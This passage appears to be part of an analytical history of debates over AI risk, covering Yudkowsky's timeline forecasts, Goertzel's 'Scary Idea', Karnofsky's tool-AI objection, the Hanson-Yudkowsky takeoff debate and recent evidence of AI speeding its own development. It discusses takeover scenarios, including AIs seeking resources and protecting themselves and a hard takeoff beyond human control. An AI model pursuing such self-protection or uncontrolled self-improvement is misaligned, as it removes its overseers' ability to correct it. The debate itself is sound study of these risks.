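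Hibbard said he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that knew the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for their benefit. Muehlhauser called the political side a very hard problem and wasn't sure whether it or the technical side was harder. He doubted that educating the public would produce wise decisions, but added that experts might do no better. Hibbard pointed to the successes of the environmental, civil rights and arms control movements.

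Hibbard and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether anyone could slow AI down. Hibbard thought it impossible, because businesses, armies, investors and doctors all wanted more capable machines. Muehlhauser thought a few key researchers might change their minds, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had when he left the Manhattan Project. He also suggested getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he warned that this might start an arms race.

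Hibbard and Muehlhauser then returned to the old technical dispute. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn those values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

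Hibbard then argued more narrowly that every reasonable person considers human extinction about the worst thing that could happen, so an AI whose values came from combining people's values, even imperfectly, should agree. Muehlhauser answered that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers would prefer a painless end to continued suffering. He added that the designers would have to define "human," and asked whether uploads or heavily enhanced people would qualify. Hibbard changed "maximally" bad to "nearly" maximally bad and stopped claiming that a broad range of solutions would work.

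He admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution, and put their disagreement down to different intuitions. Muehlhauser was also very worried about AI that served only a few people, but he was just as worried about well-intentioned builders who didn't take unintended consequences seriously enough.

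## Was the Singularity Institute overconfident, and how did it answer the charge?

Critics called the Singularity Institute overconfident about different things. Some thought Yudkowsky was too sure about when the Singularity would come, or about his own ability to bring it about. Goertzel objected to the claim that everybody else's AI would probably kill people. Holden Karnofsky, a professional charity evaluator, doubted that the Institute's own Friendly AI would be safe even if somebody finished it. These charges should be judged separately, because someone who is far too confident about a 2010 Singularity may still be right that carelessly built AI is dangerous.

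### Dates

The "Singularity 2005" T-shirts are poor evidence of overconfidence about dates. In a 1998 comment, Yudkowsky called 2005 a target and guessed that the Singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030, the same range Vinge gave. On his website he explained that he didn't "project" a date. He would have liked the Singularity to happen in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of managing it with a hundred million dollars a year. In *The Plan to Singularity* he called his schedule an "interventionist timeline", meaning it described how to change the future.

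But he also made forecasts, one in an Extropian post of 25 October 1998, *Re: QUICKIE PREDICTION NEEDED*, and another in a post of 16 October 2001, *Re: Posthuman Politics*, which he signed as the Institute's research fellow.

| When he wrote | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 2005 | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| October 1998 | | Nothing "recognizably mortal" left in the solar system by 2050 "at the absolute latest", barring a war that destroys civilisation |
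| January 2000 | 2010, or preferably 2005 | |
| October 2001 | | Nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organises a drive for it |

The 2001 post began with a joke by Eugene Leitl, another list member. Someone had wondered whether young people expect a Singularity sooner than older people do. Leitl replied that predicting a date like 2040 or 2050 had the extra advantage that a forecaster who was wrong could escape into an old people's home or a cryonics company's flask for frozen bodies. Yudkowsky thought this was a very important point. In his view, people who couldn't bear to look foolish chose late dates and then planned for the wrong decades. He called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for. He thought only a nuclear war or a violent revolt against machines could delay it that long, and he specifically excluded regulation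 and the strangling of capital markets. He then wrote, "I expose myself to the test of fire. If I'm wrong, I'm wrong."

He deserves credit for making a claim that could be proved wrong. But even if some people choose late dates because they fear embarrassment, that is not evidence for an early one. Fifteen years is also a very narrow range for an event that nobody has seen, and he needed strong evidence to put 90 percent of the probability there.

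In October 1998 he had said it was a matter of positive feedback. Hanson had quoted the simplest version of that argument on the Extropians list a month earlier, from an essay of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that computers as able as human researchers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. The next takes two years of *their* time, which is one calendar year because they now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

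2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is infinite.

In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson replied that more thinking hadn't shortened the doubling time in the past. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the speed of hardware progress, and he didn't expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would lead to exponential growth, but not why it would cause an explosion.

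Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage as an illustration. He didn't find the scenario plausible as it stood, and he considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. That is a fair defence of the passage, but it doesn't support his dates. Feedback affects how fast progress goes once machines can do the research, but it is little help in predicting when they will be able to. At the usual rate of progress, the passage put human-equivalent computers at around 2035, fifteen years after the end of the range he gave in 2001. To expect a Singularity sooner, he had to believe that good programmers could manage with much less computing power.

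Yudkowsky was overconfident about dates, and his entire 2001 range has now passed. He also seems to have lost interest in making such forecasts. In May 2006 an SL4 member, Bob Seidensticker, described him as very sceptical of predictions and asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* that popular futurism was too far gone for him to repair and that he had "larger fish to fry".

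### His own ability

In his September 1998 message, Yudkowsky gave himself five years to build a superhuman intelligence, given a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to help. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He thought he could still do it with much less computing power, using a substantial fraction of the Internet as it then was, but that it would take about ten years. He concluded that humanity needed no progress in any field but his, and wrote that "We passed the point of no return in 1996."

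Yudkowsky added that he might not be the only person who could do it. He said he was speaking for himself because he knew his own abilities and could only make a hopeful guess about someone else's. On nanotechnology he trusted Eric Drexler, its best-known theorist, and he was ready to reassure Drexler if he ever worried about programming such fast computers. He noticed that the technical experts each seemed to think their own discipline wouldn't be the one to fail. He found this encouraging, though it is also what one would expect if experts overrate their own fields.

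A person's knowledge of his own mind is good evidence of how he will do at tasks he has done before. But nobody had built a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky had no partial success to point to. His claim was not remotely justified, and he never defended it later.

People kept making the charge in other forms. In 2010, a writer using the name multifoliaterose posted *The Importance of Self-Doubt* on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had started the year before. In high school, multifoliaterose had believed that God planned for him to save the human race, and he recognised something similar in Yudkowsky's sense of his own importance. He argued that nobody could have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before visibly changing humanity's fate.

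Yudkowsky answered that if nobody could ever reasonably believe they would save the world, it would have to be because nobody is ever in a position to save it. A belief's resemblance to a youthful delusion can't show that this is true. His logic was right, but nearly everyone who has believed they would save the world has been wrong, so an outsider needs a good deal of evidence before accepting the next case. In 2010 the Institute had very little evidence that an outsider could check without following its arguments.

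### The change of mind

Yudkowsky was still in a hurry in 2001, even though he no longer trusted superior minds to work out by themselves what was good. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he placed the real break in late 2002. He looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, if the proposal was coherent enough to do anything, it would have killed everyone, including him.

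He described how his belief that things would turn out well had survived each of his earlier concessions. When he admitted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he still thought that a Singularity, once reached, would be too intelligent to go wrong. When he took up Friendly AI, he acknowledged that it might fail, but only as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt acknowledges that cars crash. He had even argued that he had accounted for the risk of a fundamental mistake and that it was worth tolerating. In 2002, he wrote, he finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me." He was "not being graded on a curve", so a bad design would kill even a well-meaning designer who followed the rules of science and led the best project in the world.

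So Yudkowsky decided to stop and say that he wasn't ready to write code. This was hard, he wrote, because people in the field respected those who had a program or at least a plan to start one, and didn't know what to make of someone who meant to build a general AI but was still trying to find out how. He also tried not to dramatize it. He had once persuaded a would-be AI builder of the danger, and the builder cried out that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought that saying this about himself would be self-flattering, and that pointing out that he had never had any code to run would be just as evasive.

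A commenter called Cormac asked how much such gross failures had affected Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. He added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake.

The admission helps Yudkowsky's credibility somewhat, because he published it against his own interest and changed what he was doing as a result. It also gives his warnings some support, since it shows that an intelligent, well-meaning person who has thought about the subject for years can miss what he later considers a fatal flaw. But this support is limited. Nobody ever built the 1997 design, so the claim that it would have killed everyone is itself a prediction from the theory he adopted afterwards. Someone who doubts the theory has no independent reason to believe the claim.

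This record mostly weakens the case for trusting Yudkowsky's certainty. He had been sure of himself in 1998, and was confident again in June 2002 about a design he had almost entirely given up by 2006. His confidence in a claim in 2008 was therefore little reason for anyone else to believe it, and readers had to judge the arguments for themselves. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, came to a similar view after reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, which gave him the impression that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. Garfinkel acknowledged that how he found his examples matters for judging how representative they are.

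Yudkowsky's mistakes before 2002 were also mostly underestimates of how hard it was to make AI safe. Correcting for that kind of mistake makes a person more cautious, and his critics soon said he had overcorrected.

### Ignorance, delay and the ticking clock

Yudkowsky's favourite reply to the charge was that uncertainty is a reason for more caution. In 2001 he expressed this as a rule that designers should prepare for the harder case. By 2008 he was comparing AI projects to people walking over ground that might contain landmines. When he told other AI builders how small a target they had to hit, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He complained that they were using their own ignorance as a "bludgeon". He argued that a person who doesn't know the rules can't work out how much her ignorance could hurt her, so she should stay where she is until she knows the ground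 is safe.

This is a good answer to a builder who says nobody has proved his AI dangerous. But it doesn't show the danger is probable, and it applies to the Institute too, since its researchers would one day have to take a step of their own.

Yudkowsky also replied that his critics were just as confident. In his September 1998 reply to Hanson, he asked whether people would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would look to us as if it had been through a Singularity. Anyone who said yes, he argued, had conceded that a Singularity was possible and was just assuming that it would happen at a comfortable speed. In the 2001 post on dates, he made the same complaint about people who planned for 2040. That complaint is reasonable against someone who is sure that change will be slow. But a critic who spreads her probability over the whole century isn't assuming that, and Yudkowsky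 had no similar answer to her.

Others replied that doing nothing was also a choice. On 9 December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and would gladly give them his ideas if someone found at least a hundred million dollars a year. But he thought humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support such projects, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking", so he concluded that the Institute had to work on AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave the Institute money, argued similarly when Karnofsky interviewed him in 2011. He thought doing nothing would be much worse, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who doubted the danger.

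They were right that waiting has consequences, but this supports almost any programme. Goertzel used the same reasoning to defend building AI quickly. It also fits badly with what Yudkowsky said he had learned in 2002. In the discussion of his 2008 post, he told readers to ignore their rivals and "the ticking clock", because otherwise they wouldn't see what the problem required. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had objected there that the clock mattered. He thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things and take longer than whoever built the first powerful AI. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that finishing sooner is pointless if the plan doesn't lead anywhere good. That is sound, but the world would still be left with whatever AI the faster group built.

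The Institute's most successful reply was that it was confident about the problem but not about the solution. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that his own theory was incomplete. In 2008 he said that he had worked out only a handful of basic problems, and that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. The two attitudes are compatible, since an engineer can see why a bridge will fall down before she knows how to build one that won't. The same distinction came up in practical terms in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), when Tallinn was asked whether the Institute had produced papers or tools that would help to make AI friendly. He said that he knew little about its research output, but that its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem, which many AI developers didn't know about.

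This reply rebuts the charge that the Institute thought it had the answer, at least after 2002. But the Institute's case then depends on how sure anyone could be about the problem, and Goertzel attacked it on that point.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel stopped being the Institute's director of research when the Institute dropped OpenCog, the open-source AGI project it had helped his company start. He remained an adviser and spoke warmly of the Singularity Summits. When he blogged about OpenCog in October 2010, readers influenced by the Institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One of them, probably not affiliated with the Institute, wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was committing the Holocaust.

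Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to the view behind these comments. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, is highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but rejected the claim that this was highly likely. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for that claim, so he put together one with four premises from what he had heard people say.

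The first claim is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. He wondered whether great intelligence might make a mind feel connected to the universe and less inclined to crush others, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite.

In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one commenter argued on economic grounds that a truly intelligent AI would cooperate with humanity, because destroying it would mean losing an endless series of exchanges that benefited both sides. Economists do hold that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with others. But other commenters pointed out that this assumes the more capable party can't turn its trading partners into something more useful, and a superintelligence might get more out of a person's atoms than out of the person's work.

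A better objection to the premise is that programmers choose an AI's design and training rather than picking a mind at random. The premise matters only if their choices leave the AI's values more or less to chance.

The second premise is that human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly lose all respect for ours. Goertzel thought human value was fairly robust, since it had changed greatly over time and already took many forms. But all those forms belong to creatures with human brains, so their variety is no evidence about the minds Yudkowsky was worried about, which lack some part of what humans have. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find its best experience and repeat it forever.

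The next premise is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and that people would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. The last premise is that a hard takeoff from an AI without a provably Friendly design would probably end badly for people. Goertzel had no strong sense of how probable this was. He expected it to depend on features of the AI that researchers would identify over the following decades by experimenting with early systems.

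Goertzel summed up his complaint by saying that pointing out that "something scary is possible" is very different from arguing that it is likely. To take invented numbers, if the chance of a hard takeoff is 0.5 and the chance that it ends in disaster is 0.6, the chance of disaster by this route is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That isn't "highly likely", but it is a greater risk than anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane. Goertzel declined to estimate either number, so he hadn't shown that the true figure was lower. He was right that the Institute's supporters had claimed more than they could show, but it doesn't follow that he was justified in going ahead.

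His case for going ahead depended on two further arguments. One was that provably safe AI probably can't be built, so waiting for it makes no sense. He already had the doubts about physics and about defining Friendliness that he and Pitt published in 2012. He had sketched his own design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any feasible general intelligence would be unpredictable to some degree.

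The other argument was that delay kills people too. Many people die every day, and Goertzel thought advanced AI could cure diseases and protect humanity from other dangerous technologies. He suggested that if the Institute's admirers could accuse him of a Holocaust, he could accuse them of killing his grandmother. He was more worried about nasty people misusing early AI than about hard takeoffs. He proposed building artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then use a tested theory to decide whether to build a superhuman AI, stop, or create an "AGI Nanny" to prevent disasters.

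Goertzel's plan is sensible if early systems stay weak long enough for people to learn from them. He saw that someone who accepted the Scary Idea would reject the plan because they wouldn't expect that much time. The plan therefore depends on the premise about takeoff, and he admitted that he couldn't estimate the odds.

The first replies he got were poor. In a comment on LessWrong, he described the usual conversation. He would ask why OpenCog would kill everybody, and someone would tell him that the argument was complicated and that he should read the blog. When he said he had read it and asked for a systematic version, he would hear that nobody had had time to write one. Someone answered that the argument was quite short but that most people rejected one of the premises because of cognitive biases, which gave a doubter no reason to accept the premise.

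Hanson once asked Yudkowsky why most of the academic experts who had considered the Institute's main arguments didn't agree with them. Someone speaking for the Institute replied that most did agree once they heard the claims stated precisely. Goertzel, however, complained that nobody had yet stated the claims precisely.

Muehlhauser made a better attempt in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Like his letters to Hibbard, it began with a list of shared beliefs, including that humanity was on a risky course in any case. The two then argued over whether AIs with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel thought they would do so mainly if many distinct AIs were competing. Muehlhauser replied that the argument had never required competition, because more resources help with almost any goal.

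Muehlhauser had the stronger argument on this point. It strengthens the claim that an AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that such an AI is likely. Goertzel had asked the Institute to show that disaster was probable, and it never gave him a satisfactory answer.

### Kruel's request for numbers

Three days after Goertzel's essay appeared, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote as XiXiDu, asked the Institute to put its reasoning in mathematical form. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Kruel (2010) wanted to see the decision procedure that had made Friendly AI the Institute's top priority, the probabilities it used, and how the Institute had arrived at them. He also wanted the Institute to compare AI with other threats to humanity's survival, weigh the disadvantages of slowing research down, and estimate how likely an intelligence explosion was compared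 with gradual and controllable progress.

In a footnote Kruel quoted Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, who had told people on a mailing list that July to stop taking the numbers so seriously and think of them as subjective. Anissimov had also urged futurists to state probabilities, because others could then record and check them, whereas someone who says "pretty likely" commits to nothing. So Kruel was asking the Institute to do what one of its own staff recommended.

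The request mattered because the same estimates for each step can give very different totals, depending on how the steps combine. Another critic on LessWrong asked whether every link in the Institute's chain of reasoning was so nearly certain that the conclusion was nearly certain too. If disaster requires four things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. But the critic allowed that the Institute might deny that its argument was a chain. If any of three independent events could cause disaster, and each has only a 20 percent chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49 percent. Until somebody wrote the argument down, nobody could tell which structure the Institute had in mind.

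One of the Institute's defenders had already told Kruel to pick a single point and show where the existing argument failed, rather than raise a handful of small doubts. That is fair advice for a debate, but Kruel was asking how the points fitted together, which he couldn't learn by testing one of them.

The Institute met about half of his request. In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon set out the argument in steps that readers could finally examine one by one. They held that there was a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, that if it came, there was a "good chance" of an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. But Anissimov had complained about phrases of this kind, and the paper contains no calculation that leads from them to the Institute's priorities.

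Leaving the numbers out has some merit, because a made-up figure can give a guess more authority than it deserves. But someone who considers the figures too uncertain to write down should also be wary of saying "almost surely".

### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which looks for the charities where donations do the most good. In May 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why he didn't recommend the Institute to donors. The post was so long that another LessWrong member began posting its objections separately for discussion. The first, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, was that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous.

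Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had succeeded by its own standards. In this scenario, it has a superhuman AI and a formal argument that the AI's goal is Friendly. The Institute believes the argument is airtight, and a hundred of the world's most able and experienced people have checked it. It then switches the AI on and lets it reshape the world. Karnofsky put the chance that this would lead to a disaster as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause at over 90 percent.

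Karnofsky's main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, who pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky added that the designers might state their values correctly and find that the values themselves were catastrophic, or that the AI might have a sound goal but a flawed picture of the world. The Institute itself held that even a small error of this kind could be fatal.

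Yudkowsky had said much the same thing four years earlier, when he wrote that a risk can kill you however good your arguments for taking it. Karnofsky applied that lesson to the day when the Institute would be ready to launch its AI. If nobody should launch an AI before knowing that it is safe, someone has to explain how a hundred experts with a proof would know.

Karnofsky's 90 percent is open to the complaint that Goertzel made about the Scary Idea, since Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The figure also doesn't settle what anyone should do. Suppose that a carefully designed Friendly AI has a 10 percent chance of turning out well and a careless one has a 1 percent chance. The careful project is then very dangerous, but it is still ten times as likely to turn out well. To recommend against it, Karnofsky needed a safer option, and he thought "tool" AI was one.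 A tool works out the answer to a question and shows it to the user, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. He thought the Institute had neglected this possibility.

Yudkowsky's formal reply dealt only with tool AI, which he argued was less obvious and less safe than Karnofsky supposed. People can judge a route on a map because they know what they want from it, but a superintelligence's plan might have too many consequences for anyone to inspect. The machine would have to choose which consequences to show, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about, which is a large part of the problem of Friendliness.

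This was a strong answer, and it removed much of the appeal of Karnofsky's alternative. But it didn't make the Institute's own plan any safer, so Karnofsky's first objection stood. A defender in the discussion wrote that the problem was finite, that people could keep working through it if they actually tried, and that this would always sound more convincing to someone who could half see how to do it. That assurance gives an outsider little reason for confidence, especially since Yudkowsky had thought he could partly see how in 2001.

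Karnofsky also questioned the Institute's ability again. Its supporters often implied that they were unusually rational, he wrote, and he would expect such people to have impressive achievements that others could recognise. After reading a draft, Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He said he was working on both problems. Karnofsky considered this reply a significant point in the Institute's favour.

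## How have the two sides' expectations held up?

### Dates

Good's forecast was the first to reach its deadline. In a passage that Vinge quoted in 1993, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this counts against him only a little, because a forecaster who claims slightly better than even odds should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

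Vinge knew that his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years resembled earlier ones. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can never fail if people keep moving the starting point, so Vinge added an outer range of 2005 to 2030.

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without a mind that surpassed people in nearly every kind of thinking. That forecast failed, since he said in the body of his essay that he expected such a mind to be created. In the abstract he predicted only "the technological means" to create one. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that same month, and if refined versions of such systems eventually become superhuman, this weaker prediction was arguably right. His wider range is still open until the end of 2030. Yudkowsky guessed the same range in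 1998, and would have done better to keep it than to replace it in 2001 with a narrower one that has now expired.

Platt's complaint applied to forecasters generally. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters had predicted it would come 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Experts' forecasts were much like everyone else's, and forecasts that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. In a 2014 paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert judgement about AI dates was unreliable and that forecasters should admit to more uncertainty.

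If people say "about twenty years" whatever the year is, their predictions are mostly evidence about the people making them. Vinge's range, 12 to 37 years ahead, was more cautious than most, and it has not yet been proved wrong in large part because it is so wide.

### Signs to watch for

Vinge's predictions about signs have held up better than his predictions about dates. In his 1998 replies, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had obviously never been possible. They might appeal to "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule he made up, under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each step of improvement would then take ten times as much hardware as the one before. He warned that this wasn't a true principle and that he hadn't defined "effectiveness".

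Modern AI may obey something like this rule, but the rule hasn't stopped it because researchers have kept multiplying their hardware. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which reviewed old predictions about fifteen years after the 2008 debate, the computing power researchers used for machine learning doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. That is sixteen doublings, or a factor of about 65,500, enough for nearly five of Vinge's steps.

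Vinge placed more trust in another sign, that programmers would turn to methods borrowed from biology. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years (2008 to 2013), people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. People usually date the current period of AI from AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that learned to recognise images. Its makers trained it on examples, as one might train an animal, instead of writing out rules for recognising a cat. So this sign appeared on time. Whether it points to the Singularity depends on how good Vinge's reasons were for linking the two.

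Vernor Vinge has so far been wrong about the easiest route to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he thought it very likely that amplifying human minds would be easier than building artificial ones, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Of all the projects he listed, he thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was moving fastest and might bring on the Singularity first. AI has since advanced much faster than direct links between brains and computers. The Internet did matter a great deal, but mainly because it held the text from which language models learned.

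### Gradual or sudden change

Vinge and Yudkowsky both expected the last stage to be very fast. Vinge described what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the start, and in 1998 Yudkowsky thought the whole process could take a fraction of a second. Vinge also expected little warning, and imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic".

OpenAI's earlier models could already do a lot. *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a commentator's essay, lists some of the steps. GPT-2 learned to string symbols together coherently, GPT-4 to solve mathematical problems and write competitive code, and GPT-6 to take on Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The public therefore had some warning of each new model from the one before. But a hard takeoff begins at roughly human level, so years of visible progress up to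 that level don't rule one out.

In his 1998 comment for Hanson's symposium, Max More had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically. He argued that the world was already full of human-level intelligences, and its cognitive scientists hadn't yet made anyone much smarter. A machine that thought faster might do no better without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Research communities already get some of the benefit of speed by dividing the work among many people.

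More also doubted that superintelligence would change everything within weeks, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a very intelligent machine would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and companies. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work.

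In the same symposium, Hanson attacked the reasoning behind an intelligence explosion. Suppose an engineer redesigns herself to be 1 percent smarter, then uses her new ability to do it again. This leads to an explosion only if the next 1 percent is no harder to find than the last. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but steadily. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. Hanson added that a one-time gain in intelligence gives the economy a one-time jump, not a permanently higher growth rate.

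Until recently nobody could test any of this, because AI did very little AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying how fast models from the company Anthropic were improving. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It estimated that AI itself might account for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it called this figure uncertain. It was convinced that the acceleration didn't come from Anthropic scaling up its training computers more quickly. METR also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the following year.

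On the simplest reading, Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, so it makes what used to be a year's progress in a little over six months. AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the old pace. Without AI, the company would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace.

This is strong evidence against anyone who thought that AI would never speed up its own development. But it doesn't yet tell us whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about what happens next. If the pace stays at 1.9, Anthropic has had one jump of the kind Hanson described. Suppose instead that every further "year" of progress multiplies the pace by 1.9 again. The time those years take is then

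1/1.9 + 1/1.9² + 1/1.9³ + … = about 1.11 calendar years,

and infinitely many of them would fit into fourteen months. A single measurement fits both cases. Several more over the next year or two would help to separate them, as long as METR's methods hold up. It relied partly on confidential research, interviews and data about unreleased models, which outsiders can't easily check, and it looked at only one company.

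Other evidence favours caution. METR itself said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems can change themselves, keep the changes that help and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies did not establish that this self-improvement reliably accelerates. Wen distinguishes self-improvement from repeated optimisation, in which a system gets better at a task without getting better at improving. Wen considers the quality of feedback one of the main constraints, because a system that misjudges its changes will keep harmful ones.

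Researchers have tried small versions of the self-improvement loop. According to elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?*, a tool called A-Evolve-Training tuned a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds, using the results of each round to decide what to try in the next. The model's scores improved moderately. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told *Live Science* that the idea of an AI magically starting to produce better and better AIs was nonsense. In his view, a system can't keep improving unless it can also improve its training, obtain more hardware and pass demanding real-world tests.

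This is very close to what More said in 1998, and the demand for hardware supports them both. The AI industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure, which has to be physically built. But METR's finding weakens the argument somewhat. Anthropic's models apparently began improving nearly twice as fast while the computing power used to train them grew no faster than before, so physical limits leave room for a good deal of acceleration.

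AI has accelerated its own development, as Vinge and Yudkowsky expected, but this has taken years and involved people throughout, as More and Hanson expected. It is not yet known whether a short and violent stage will follow.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already moved on from how fast AI would improve to who would benefit. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts on this from late 2008 and a transcript of a live debate from June 2011. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to far outpace everyone else. Hanson accepted that machines might make the whole economy grow much faster, but he thought many competitors would grow together.

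Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have been so far ahead, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that visiting the future to see modern software would hardly have helped Engelbart, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

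Yudkowsky wasn't impressed by the comparison, because Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them. He preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human intelligence, where he thought a small change in design had made an enormous difference. He said in 2011 that humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago and have almost the same brain areas, yet chimpanzees play no part in the modern economy.

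Hanson asked how many such changes were left to find. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would together multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. But there are nearly ten billion people, so he reckoned that an AI able to take over the world would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person. That would take 33 or 34 doublings, and more if the AI started below human level. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the visible flaws in human thinking would make scientific work at least a thousand times faster. He also guessed, from reading about cognitive science, that researchers were about ten big insights away from human-level AI.

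*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares what they said with what happened, and finds Hanson slightly ahead overall.

| The question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising road to AI? | No | Yes | Modern systems don't need it |
| Will AI come before emulations of human brains? | Probably | Probably not, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
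| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks |
| Does an advance in one project help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Most projects now use the same basic design, so advances spread |
| What matters more, clever algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Huge increases in computing power drove much of the progress |

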